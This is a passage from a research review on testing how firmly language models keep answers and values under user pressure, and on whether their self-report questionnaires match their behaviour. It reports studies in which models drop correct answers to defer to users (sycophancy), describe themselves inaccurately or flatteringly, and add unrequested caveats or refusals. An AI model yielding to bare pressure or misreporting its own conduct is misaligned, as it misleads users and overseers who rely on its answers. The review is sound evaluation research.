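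They take this as a sign that post-training gives models a bleaker view of the world. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and a model could score in or near the human range by answering at random. Random answers would average 2.5 on every scale, which is inside the human range for safe (1.97 to 3.79) and alive (1.86 to 4.16), and just below it for good (2.62 to 4.08). The original model's answers also varied more between runs. Post-training may therefore have replaced a positive view of the world with a negative one, or it may have produced definite answers where the model previously had something closer to non-attitudes.

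Later stages of training may change a model's positions less. In *Value Drifts* (2025), models acquired positions from training on example conversations and largely kept them after further training on people's preferences between answers. But that further training used popular general-purpose datasets, which may rarely have challenged those positions. Training a model on answers that contradict its position would better test whether the position lasts.

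## Whether different tests of pressure agree

Psychologists judge whether a proposed attribute of attitude strength, such as certainty or extremity, belongs on the list partly by whether it predicts resistance to change. This assumes that resistance is one measurable thing. Experimenters pressure language models in many ways, such as having a user state the opposite opinion, express doubt, insult the model or present an argument. If models that withstand one kind of pressure also withstand the others, researchers can use any of them to test resistance. Otherwise, a finding that certainty or extremity predicts resistance holds only for the kind of pressure used in the experiment.

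Huang and Zhang compared several kinds of pressure directly. They took 240 short first-person accounts from a collection of moral examples and asked eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. They then replayed each conversation, including the model's own answer, added one sentence from the user and asked for a final answer.

The user's sentence had nine versions. Three stated the opposite opinion with different degrees of confidence, and one agreed with the model. Three disputed the answer without offering another answer, ranging from doubt to confident denial. One insulted the answer, and one insulted the model. A control condition used the same conversation without the user's sentence.

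In one account, the narrator pours water on someone's open wound to remove bacteria. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 preliminary answers and again in the control condition. When the user was fairly confident that pouring the water was wrong, the model switched to "wrong".

### Subtracting changes that would have happened anyway

The usual measure of resistance is the flip rate, the percentage of answers that change after the user's message. But a model may change its answer simply because someone asks again, so a raw flip rate mixes social pressure with random variation. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

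| | Answers changed after the message | Answers changed without it | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38% | 26% | 12 points |
| Model B | 30% | 2% | 28 points |

Model A has the higher flip rate, but the message had more than twice as much effect on Model B. The 26 per cent figure is realistic, since in an arithmetic task that Huang and Zhang also used, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 per cent of its answers without any pressure.

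To measure the effect of an objection, the control has to keep the model's earlier answer in the conversation. Suppose a model calls an action acceptable in 80 per cent of fresh conversations. A fresh answer would contradict an earlier "acceptable" 20 per cent of the time, but with the earlier answer still in the conversation, the model might change it only 5 per cent of the time. If an objection raises this to 25 per cent, its effect is 20 points, although a comparison with fresh answers would put it at 5. On the moral questions, models in the control condition changed their answers far less often than independent answers would have differed.

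The result also depends on which answer the experimenter replays. When Huang and Zhang replayed an answer that a model gave only in a minority of its attempts, the model often returned to its usual one. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna changed about 39 per cent of these minority answers even when the user agreed with them. An experimenter who samples one answer and then objects to it will sometimes mistake such a return for yielding to the objection.

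### Opinions and disputes rank models differently

After this subtraction, opposing opinions changed 12 to 13 per cent of answers on average, and the two stronger disputes changed 7.5 to 8.8 per cent. Insults and bare doubt changed 1.8 to 2.9 per cent. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an older experiment in which bare doubt changed 46 per cent of answers. That experiment lacked the control, but it also used different models and tasks, so the missing control can't explain the whole gap.

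The more important result concerns which models changed their answers. The three opposing opinions ranked ten of the models similarly, with an average rank correlation of .82, and the three disputes agreed at .88. But the average correlation between an opinion and a dispute was −.01. The table shows the effects on four of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | Fairly confident opinion | Hedged dispute |
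|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 appears much firmer than Sonnet 5 when tested with opinions, but testing with disputes suggests the opposite. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two tests lack convergent validity.

Unreliable measurement does not explain why models rank differently under opinions and disputes. When Huang and Zhang reworded the messages, model rankings under the original and new wordings correlated at .93 for the opinion and .61 for the hedged dispute. Measures with those reliabilities could still correlate at about √(.93 × .61) = .75 if they measured the same thing. With a reliability of .61, though, a single wording is a poor measure even of how models respond to disputes. In Sonnet 5, rewording the hedged dispute changed its effect by about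 20 points, five times the effect in the table. But the rankings under opinions and disputes also differed when the test was repeated with 80 new accounts and new wordings of every message.

It is unclear why the two kinds of pressure differ. There are only two possible verdicts, so a user who says one is wrong implies the other, and stating an opinion gives the model little extra information. The messages also differed in how confident the user sounded, and the experiment does not separate the effect of confidence from the effect of naming a verdict.

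The disagreement also depends on the answer format. In the main experiment, models replied freely and ended with a verdict. When they had to answer yes or no, the correlation between opinions and disputes rose to .65, but some of that increase looks like method variance, because pressure often made models more likely to say "no" whatever the question. A model that has called an action acceptable can reverse itself by answering "no" when asked if the action was acceptable, or "yes" when asked if it was wrong. When Huang and Zhang counted only reversals that required a "yes", the correlation was .34.

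### Twelve ways to contradict a model

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied the effect of wording on factual questions. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, and counted a "collapse" when the model explicitly adopted a particular false answer proposed by the user. They compared their standard contradiction with 12 others, which two of them had written before seeing any responses. The last two columns are in percentage points:

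| Model | Questions | Average difference from the standard wording | Range across the 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 36 | −13.2 | −22.2 to +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | −22.3 | −35.1 to −8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 23 | −29.0 | −43.5 to −4.3 |

The standard wording therefore made all three models look easier to overturn than a typical contradiction did. The average difference for DeepSeek was more than twice that for Qwen, so the wording could also affect how the models rank. The ranges are less certain because one question accounts for 2.8 points for Qwen and 4.3 for DeepSeek.

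One remedy is to report sensitivity to wording as a separate score. *SyPS* (2026) does this for social situations and finds that some models side with the user under nearly every wording, while others do so moderately often on average but vary a lot with the wording.

Models can also differ in what they do after yielding. In their main experiment, Dutta and colleagues put pressure on models with up to four messages. Llama 3.2 3B collapsed on 95.8 per cent of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly, and a 7B DeepSeek model on 92.5 per cent, so the two seem about equally weak. But when the researchers asked again later in the same conversation, Llama gave the right answer in only 8 per cent of its collapsed cases, while DeepSeek gave it in all 62 of its own. DeepSeek's collapse looks more like a temporary concession than a lasting change.

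### Arguments by the same model and by others

The messages in the tests described so far expressed disagreement but gave few reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to test the effect of reasons without social pressure. They had seven models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In a new conversation, a model answered a question and, if it was right, read one of these arguments and answered again. The prompt presented the argument as reasoning in favour of another option, not as a user's opinion. Flip rates ranged from 17.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

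Models changed their answers less often after other models' arguments than after their own, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but the direction of the effect varied. Qwen3.5-4B changed 71.9 per cent of its answers after its own arguments and 61.7 per cent after those of other models, while Llama 3.3 70B was 4 points more likely to change after other models' arguments. Telling a model that it had written the argument made all seven models change their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 points. Since the argument was the same, even this test did not measure responses to reasons alone.

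The model being challenged accounted for 76.7 per cent of the variance in flip rates, and the model that wrote the argument accounted for 12 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that resistance is a consistent property of a model. However, every argument came in the same kind of prompt and concerned the same set of questions, so the agreement across argument-writing models is closer to reliability than to convergent validity. Nikeghbal and colleagues also had no control in which they asked again without an argument, and a model might change its answer when asked again, even at the temperature of zero that they used.

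Resistance to one kind of pressure carries over fairly well between tasks. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that several other models unanimously favoured a wrong answer. The models' rankings for resistance correlated at .97 between two multiple-choice tests, and at .74 and .65 between those tests and a free-recall test. Some of this agreement may reflect knowledge, because models that were more accurate on the multiple-choice tests also conformed less. One exception was Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, which was the steadiest model on both multiple-choice tests but gave up 63 per cent of its right answers on the recall test.

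How often arguments change a model's answers depends heavily on the subject. In experiments by Nikeghbal and colleagues, arguments changed 80.8 per cent of answers about moral disputes but only 20.9 per cent of answers in elementary mathematics. Tests on facts may therefore overstate how well a model's stated values would survive an argument.

### When a model ought to change its answer

A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on all these tests, but it would also ignore good reasons to change them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge whether a change is warranted based on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By this standard, a model makes an error of judgement when it gives up a well-supported answer for a user's guess, even if the guess happens to be right.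 Trusting a normally reliable textbook is not such an error, even if the page contains a misprint.

In the wound example, Sonnet 5's original answer assumed that the water was clean. The model has good reason to reconsider if the user adds that the water came from a ditch, but very little if the user says only that they feel fairly confident the action was wrong. A flip rate counts a changed answer the same way in both cases.

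A more useful measure would compare how a model responds to strong and weak arguments against the same answer. Its score would be the percentage of answers it changes after strong arguments minus the percentage it changes after weak ones. A model that changes 70 per cent after strong arguments and 60 per cent after weak ones would score 10 points, while one that changes 40 and 5 per cent would score 35. A model that never changes its answers would score zero, as would one that always does.

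Ma, Zou and colleagues (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026) ran a test close to this one on four small open models. After a correct answer, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure, while after an incorrect one, the model received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Right answers abandoned after pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a note | Wrong answers corrected when the user stated the note's content |
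|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 abandoned right answers about a quarter as often as Llama 3.1 did, but it corrected wrong answers almost as often. This shows that a model can withstand pressure and still respond to evidence. The comparison would be fairer if both pressure and evidence were applied to the same answers, because models may hold right answers more firmly than wrong ones.

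After three models had answered correctly, Dutta and colleagues sent them messages that each contained a false correction and a verified passage supporting the true answer. Only 22 of the models' 115 final answers were right, so the false claim evidently affected their answers more than the evidence did.

Making a model more resistant to pressure can also make it worse at accepting corrections. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers on a fact-checking task. Training reduced the share of right answers it abandoned under pressure by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence by about 50 points. Whenever a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked the question again in fresh conversations and kept the result only if two of the new answers agreed. This reduced lasting false answers from 2 in 200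 to none, but it also reduced successful corrections from 163 in 200 to none. Kim and Flanigan found that telling models to judge independently of other people's views reduced helpful and harmful changes by almost the same amount. Someone who measured only resistance would have recorded all three interventions as improvements.

In experiments by Hussain and Nielbo, reasoning before answering helped models both keep right answers and correct wrong ones in subjects where they could usually work out the answer themselves. They became 7.2 points more likely to keep a right answer when their peers were wrong, and 9.6 points more likely to accept a correction when their peers were right. On harder questions and recall questions, where reasoning helps less, it improved one only by making the other worse.

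### Sycophancy and persuasion

Sycophancy is a shift towards the view a user expresses, while persuasion is a response to reasons. Huang and Zhang's results on arithmetic problems with known answers illustrate why the two should be measured separately. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15 per cent to at least 70 per cent after four of the six polite messages of disagreement, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. When the user expressed a fairly confident opinion, Sonnet changed its wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than its right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any new calculation, and after the same message it changed its right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. A flip rate, which measures only how often a model changes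 its answer, would not distinguish Sonnet's self-correction from Haiku's deference.

There is also evidence that models' tendencies to follow users and to follow credible sources are related. Shapira and colleagues gave models suggested answers attributed either to the user or to a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of users' suggestions and 27 per cent of credible sources', compared with 78 and 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. This difference may arise partly because Opus holds its original answers more firmly against any challenge. But when the researchers instructed one model to be less sycophantic, it also followed credible sources less, and across frontier models and instructions the two reductions correlated at .87. Models followed users' false claims about as often when only an independent grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain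 if they agree mainly to win the user's approval.

Evidence from inside the models is mixed on whether sycophancy and deference to sources share a mechanism. In two small models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that contributed to sycophancy, and both models also became less responsive to credible sources. When they selected weights again using only credible sources, about a third matched the original set, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they repeated the original selection with new examples. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) instead removed a pattern of activation linked to cited sources, and models then followed sources 65 to 80 points less often. Removing patterns linked to the user or the assistant had much less effect on how often models followed sources. Both studies would be consistent with mechanisms that are partly shared and partly separate.

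Both studies, however, compare claims made by a user with claims attributed to a source. An answer attributed to a textbook gives the model no argument to assess, so neither study shows whether models follow users and good arguments for the same reason. Even if they do, researchers would need to score the two separately, because a single score could not show that reducing sycophancy had also made a model ignore evidence.

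### Convergence before calling a value robust

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models neutrally worded questions about 107 contested issues and added arguments written by people. The models changed their position on many issues, but some arguments had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. For example, arguments against banning TikTok moved Llama 3.1 8B towards a ban by 12.2 points. The researchers deliberately do not say whether it is better for a model to change its position more or less often.

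Strength is a property of a particular attitude, so comparing models is also not quite enough. To call a model's commitment to honesty robust, researchers would have to show that it survives pressure strong enough to overturn the same model's weaker values. The values that survive opposing opinions should also be the ones that survive disputes, weak arguments and group disagreement. Researchers would need to test each kind of pressure with several wordings, more than one answer format and a control without the pressure. Agreement between the tests should then be close to the maximum their reliability allows, like the .75 calculated above, rather than near zero.

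Some models may hardly change their answers under pressure. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, opposing opinions had almost no effect on Opus 5's moral verdicts. When the researchers replayed the first answer GPT-6 Astra had given on its usual side, the model changed only 2 of 24,000 answers across all conditions. None of the messages contained a reason, so this consistency fits a well-founded position and a rigid one equally well.

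To distinguish the two, researchers would need to add strong arguments and relevant new facts, such as the ditch water. People who don't know how any model responds to the arguments could rate their strength in advance. A model with a robust commitment to honesty should keep it when a user merely disapproves, but should still reconsider a particular verdict when it learns that telling the truth would reveal a refugee's hiding place to a pursuer.

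## Questionnaire scores, behaviour and a shared response factor

Testing how a value holds up under several kinds of pressure takes thousands of conversations, while a model can rate the value's importance, or its own certainty about it, in one. Questionnaires could replace much of this testing if their scores predicted what models do. Two large studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether they do, although neither measures attitude strength. In one, models answer questions about habits such as adding disclaimers, and in the other, they complete questionnaires about human personality, emotions and values. Ratings of importance and certainty are also self-reports, so whatever distorts the answers in these studies could distort those ratings too.

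### A questionnaire written for models

Most earlier studies gave models human personality tests and found that the scores matched behaviour poorly, which may be because human traits don't describe how chatbots differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this possible problem by writing 300 items about chatbot behaviours such as agreeing too readily or refusing harmless requests. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

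Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that loaded clearly on one of them:

- responsiveness, or adapting to the user and engaging warmly;
- deference, or keeping to the request and withholding judgement;
- guardedness, or being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests;
- boldness, or being original, confident and opinionated;
- verbosity, or adding disclaimers, preambles and offers that nobody asked for.

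All five scales were highly reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .930. Alpha measures how well the items of a scale hang together. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For a given average correlation between items, alpha rises with the number of items. The verbosity scale has 19, so an average correlation of only .45 is enough for an alpha of .94. Some of the coherence also comes from the selection of statements, because Contreras chose ones that correlated in these 25 models. Alpha hardly changed when Contreras recalculated it from runs not used in the selection, but those runs came from the same models. They show that the models repeat their answers, but they don't show whether the statements would correlate in other models.

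To compare the scores with behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five responses to each from every model. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses on the same five characteristics. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all 2,500 except those from its own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The third column gives estimates of what the correlations in the second would be if both measures were perfectly reliable.

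| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Same, corrected for unreliability | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.18 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.18 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .14 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 | .20 | .53 |

Self-reports and human ratings correlated at only .09 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −.07 to .18. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as when someone who is late every day consistently describes himself as punctual.

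Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the result. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five, and a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at up to .78, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it as 1.92 standard deviations more guarded.

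The result for any single factor is much less certain than the average. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to differ reliably from zero, so a moderately valid scale could easily have gone undetected. The human ratings also cover all 20 requests, though only four were meant to bring out each characteristic. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, gives a model little reason to be cautious. On the four requests meant to bring out guardedness, self-reports and ratings correlated at .35 (p = .08), so the scale may contain some information about caution. But the correlation was −.42 on the four requests for responsiveness, and the average over the five factors was .01.

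Models' self-reports did not agree across question formats. Contreras had written statements and situations for the same 12 characteristics, and the two kinds of item ranked the models in unrelated ways (an average correlation of −.07). The scales therefore lack convergent validity, even before they are compared with behaviour. Other research also found that stated values predicted models' preferred actions weakly, but it compared a general value with a particular situation, whereas Contreras's statements described exactly the kind of behaviour that people later rated.

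### Verbosity and the model judges

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is 71 per cent of the maximum the measures' reliability allowed. The interval around it includes zero (−.18 to .70), but a separate analysis provides some support. When Contreras compared the models on one request at a time, self-reported verbosity was the only scale that reliably correlated with the ratings (an average correlation of .22, p = .008).

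Even so, models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words (.12). People seem to have rated how much unrequested material a response contained, which is closer to what the questionnaire statements describe. Contreras suggests that training presents caution as more desirable than elaboration, so models describe themselves as careful whether or not they are. If so, models' ratings of importance are especially prone to this bias, since few traits are seen as more desirable than caring about honesty.

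Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings and at .18 with people's ratings, so a researcher who had used only model judges might have concluded that the responsiveness scale was valid. The judges and the models describing themselves may share a standard, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Using three judges does not protect against this, because their agreement can come from a shared bias.

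This explanation is tentative. The difference between .53 and .18 is just significant (p = .04), and Contreras did not correct for testing several factors. If self-reports, judges' ratings and human ratings all reflected one underlying quality, self-reports and human ratings should have correlated at about .3 or more, and .18 is not reliably below that. Length and formatting do not explain the judges' agreement with the self-reports, which rose to .67 when Contreras controlled for both. Bias in the judges is clearer for verbosity, where their ratings correlated with word count at .87 and people's ratings at .44, so the judges were largely measuring length.

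### One component behind 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) asked whether different questionnaires measure different things in models. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects from anxiety and empathy to religion and conspiracy theories. Each request contained one item, and the model replied with a number.

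The researchers first ran a separate factor or principal component analysis for each questionnaire and used the first factor or component to calculate one score per model. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of measures that varies most between respondents. The researchers then standardised the scores, so that a questionnaire with 100 items counted no more than one with five, and ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 45 scores for each of 50 models.

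The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in the 45 scores, and the second for 12.0 per cent. With this many models, the first component would have accounted for about 8 per cent by chance if the scores had been unrelated. Thirty-two of the scores had correlations with the first component above .50 or below -.50. Much of a model's apparent profile of empathy, self-control and well-being therefore reflects its position on one dimension.

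However, the 47.1 per cent figure describes the summary scores, not the answers themselves. One of the questionnaires, HEXACO, uses 100 items to measure six personality traits in people. The researchers kept only its first component, which accounted for 28.9 per cent of the variance in models' answers. The second stage therefore left out any other differences between models that HEXACO might have detected. The dominant component is strong evidence of a common tendency, but weaker evidence that models differ in little else.

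### Inner experience and flattering answers

Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension" because it seems partly to reflect how readily a model claims to have experiences like a person's. Their most direct evidence comes from three psychology students who, without seeing any model's answers, rated 300 of the items on, among other things, how much each concerned the respondent's inner life and how good agreeing with it would make the respondent look.

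The researchers then compared these ratings with the correlation between models' answers to each item and their scores on the component. Items about inner life tended to have higher correlations (r = .225), and items that made the respondent look good tended to have lower ones (r = −.385). Both relations held in a regression that included all six rated properties. Models with high scores on the component were thus more likely to endorse statements such as "I am confused about how I feel", while models with low scores were more likely to choose answers that made them look good.

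In another analysis, the models were asked to answer as a typical person would. If their usual disagreements arise because some claim experiences and others decline to, they should disagree less when describing somebody else. The variance between models fell by about 61 per cent for a typical item. Each model was then given a score that put most weight on the items where the variance fell furthest, and this score correlated at .864 with the component. Because both scores use the same answers, the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Asking models to answer as a typical person could also make their answers more alike on any subject. The items with the largest falls include ones about mental imagery and inner speech, but also one about persistence at tasks and one about clothes.

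The interpretation in terms of inner experience and social desirability leaves a lot unexplained. The six ratings accounted for 22.1 per cent of the variation in how closely items were related to the component, not of the differences between models. Some of the remaining variation must be random, because models gave the same number only 70.5 per cent of the time when given an identical item twice.

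A general readiness to agree may be another part. The students' ratings of what each item means would not capture this tendency, because it would affect items whatever they mean. The ten items with the most negative correlations give some reason to suspect it. Seven come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, which normally uses 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, models high on the component were agreeing with these items too, and the correlations are negative because lower numbers mean stronger agreement.

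Contreras cites an earlier study in which models' answers to a personality test moved towards the socially desirable end of the scale by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they worked through the items, with a larger shift in more capable models. Both 2026 studies gave each item in a separate request, which should limit this shift because the model can't tell how many such questions it has already answered. Separate requests don't remove the problem, though, because a single item can be enough to show which answer is flattering.

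Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that the component comes from post-training, in which developers make models agreeable but discourage them from presenting themselves as human. It doesn't look like a consistent company policy, though, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and its Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54, when scores across the 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. A high score also doesn't indicate that a model has the experiences it claims.

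### The risk for ratings of importance and certainty

Two items in this study resemble measures of attitude strength. "Once I've made up my mind other people can seldom change my opinion", a self-report of resistance, had the highest correlation with the component (.829). "How I dress is important to me", an importance rating, had the lowest (−.817).

Two answers that are each so closely related to a third quantity can't be unrelated to each other. With correlations of a and b with the component, their own correlation has to lie within

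ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For .829 and −.817, that gives a range from −.35 to −1.00, provided the same models answered both items. If low numbers meant agreement on the clothes question, models that call their clothes important also tend to claim that they are hard to persuade. A researcher could take this as evidence that important attitudes are harder to change, but no model was asked about an attitude it found important, and nobody tried to persuade any of them.

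Ratings of importance and certainty could be correlated for the same reason. The typical questionnaire score in the study correlated at .728 with the component, so two such scores would correlate at .728 × .728 = .53 even if they had nothing else in common. Questions about strength seem well suited to picking up the tendency. "How deeply do you care about wearing a face covering?" is about a feeling, so a model trained not to claim feelings might give a low rating to every issue. A model also makes itself look good both by reporting that it cares about honesty and by reporting that it is certain of it.

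The two parts of the tendency would bias results differently. Readiness to claim inner experience differs between models and probably raises or lowers most of a model's importance ratings together, so it would distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between one model's values. Social desirability differs between issues as well as between models. It could raise a model's importance and certainty ratings for honesty and leave both lower for ambition, which would produce a correlation between the two ratings even within a single model.

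Researchers could estimate the tendency from unrelated items and remove it statistically. Suppose importance and certainty correlate at .60 across models, and each correlates at .70 with the response component. The correlation that remains after controlling for the component is

(.60 − .70 × .70) / (1 − .70²) = .11/.51 = .22

The correction could remove too much, because a model's readiness to claim that it cares might be related to how firmly it holds its values. Neither study asked for ratings of how important or certain a particular attitude was, so nobody knows how closely such ratings follow the component.

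### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in people and models

Comparing strength scores between people and models requires measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, explain it with a simple equation for the answer to one item:

answer = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the respondent's true level of what the item is supposed to measure, and ε is random error. The loading λ is how much the answer rises with each unit of ξ, and α is the expected answer when ξ is zero. An item is invariant if respondents with the same ξ give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to.

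Suppose a certainty item has an intercept of α = 1 and a loading of λ = 1 for people, but α = 4 and λ = 0.5 for models. A person with a true certainty of 4 and a model with a true certainty of 2 would both answer 5. If only α differed, researchers could still compare differences between respondents within each group, but not the average person with the average model. With these unequal loadings, a one-point difference in answers reflects a one-point difference in true certainty between people, but a two-point difference between models.

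A loose check is whether models' answers form the same factors as people's. According to Contreras, researchers who gave three models a Big Five personality test found no sign of the five traits, even where alpha was acceptable. The models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, by up to 1.5 scale points. Contreras found the same tendency in one trait. On a 44-item Big Five test, the extraversion scale had an alpha of .167 because models described themselves as more extraverted on items where agreeing indicated extraversion than on items where disagreeing did. The other four scales were more consistent, with alphas between .63 and .80.

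Average scores can't replace this check. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the same answer can look human. If it answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5, and half of the items are reverse-scored, its average score will be 3. That is within the range of people's averages on the five traits in one reference sample, which ran from 2.89 to 3.66.

Sühr and colleagues argue that invariance can't be assumed between models either, since developers train them on different data. If one model has learned to express doubt in nearly everything it writes and another has learned to sound sure, a certainty rating of 5 would mean different things for the two. This may be one reason certainty predicts resistance better within a model than between models.

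### Simulated respondents and the model itself

A factor analysis needs respondents who differ. Both Contreras and Plisiecki et al. treated each model as one respondent. Contreras also weighted the 30 runs so that each model counted once, because repeated answers from the same model are not independent. The alternative is to have one model play many different people. This easily produces hundreds of respondents, but the differences between them come from the prompts. Their answers reflect how the model predicts people's opinions fit together, which may have little to do with the model's own opinions.

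Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested how realistic such simulated people are. They had survey answers from 263 Lithuanian employees about engagement, performance and attitudes to change at work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, role and education, and asked the models to answer as each employee.

The simulated employees used a much narrower part of the scale than the real ones. For a typical model, the standard deviation of an item was about half that for real employees. Yet alpha was higher for the simulated employees in 79 per cent of comparisons, by a median of .05. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the restricted range inflated reliability.

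A narrower range does not raise alpha by itself, because dividing every answer by two leaves all the correlations unchanged. Alpha rises if models lose more of the variation that is specific to each item than of the variation the items share. The invented figures below are for a scale of six items:

| | Shared variance | Item-specific variance | SD of an item | Correlation between items | Alpha |
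|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.22 | .33 | .75 |
| Model that narrows both equally | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | .33 | .75 |
| Model that loses mostly item-specific variance | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | .67 | .92 |

The last row is consistent with the audit. A real employee may be keen on a reorganisation in general but dread one part of it, while a simulated one tends to be keen on all of it. By the audit's criterion, 67 per cent of the models' subscale pairs were too closely related to count as separate, compared with 33 per cent in the human data. A strength questionnaire could produce the same result, with high alphas for importance and certainty but no real distinction between the two.

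The factor structures were harder to judge, because matching two sets of factors always produces some agreement by chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė estimated this chance agreement by shuffling the item labels. For work engagement, the loadings of simulated and real employees had an average similarity of .859, compared with .764 when the labels were shuffled. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance on this questionnaire. On the two questionnaires about change, 21 and 17 models did no better than chance, including a few whose analysis produced no usable solution. By contrast, all 30 models with a usable solution for performance reproduced its structure better than chance.

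The models reproduced many of the broad relations found in real employees. In 36 of the 37 models, attitudes to change were positively related to performance through engagement, although the effect was usually too large. But equations fitted to the simulated answers predicted real employees' performance worse, on average, than guessing the mean would have (R² = −.14, compared with .28 for an equation fitted to other real employees).

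Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report better results in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 a 13-item questionnaire about shopping on Amazon. It measures how useful and easy to use people find product recommendations, and whether they intend to keep buying. Each model answered the questionnaire 500 times, and 248 people each answered it once.

In three of the models, every item was closely related to the others on its own scale. LLaMA-2 fell below the usual minimum alpha of .70 on two of the three scales, with .68 for ease of use and .41 for the intention to buy. All four models met the usual criterion for discriminant validity, that a scale must share more variance with its own items than with the other scales. In GPT-4o, the scales correlated with one another at .53 to .62, below the threshold of about .9. These results are evidence that models can distinguish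 related ideas when they answer a questionnaire, and the newer model in each family did better.

Raising the temperature hardly changed the models' answers, so to get variation, Li and colleagues chose the first question in each run at random, filled in a random answer, and let the model answer the remaining questions given the answers so far. If the random answer was that recommendations are not at all enjoyable, the model answered the rest as a shopper who dislikes recommendations might. The questionnaire therefore measures whether the model can continue a pattern of answers sensibly, not a view of Amazon that the model already held.

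The models also matched people less closely than the reported validity suggests. Usefulness and ease of use both predicted the intention to buy in people and in all four models. But ease of use was by far the better predictor in people (a coefficient of .65, against .22 for usefulness), while usefulness was the better one in every model. Li and colleagues use "predictive validity" to mean that two scales predict a third in the same questionnaire, which does not test whether scores predict behaviour.

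Questionnaire scores can predict behaviour when a prompt has assigned the personality. Contreras cites research on 18 models in which personality descriptions in the prompt changed the text the models wrote in the expected direction. This is compatible with Contreras's average correlation of .09, because the earlier research compared the same model in different roles, while Contreras compared different models without roles. Similarly, a model playing a stubborn person may rate an issue as very important and refuse to give way on it, but the importance ratings it gives without a role might not predict which of its values it gives up under pressure.

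## How to test several strength measures together in models

No published study appears to have measured importance, certainty, extremity, accessibility and ambivalence in the same language models and checked which of these measures predict resistance. Wang and Koch came closest for values by measuring extremity, confidence and several kinds of resistance on the same moral dilemmas. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) came closest for facts.

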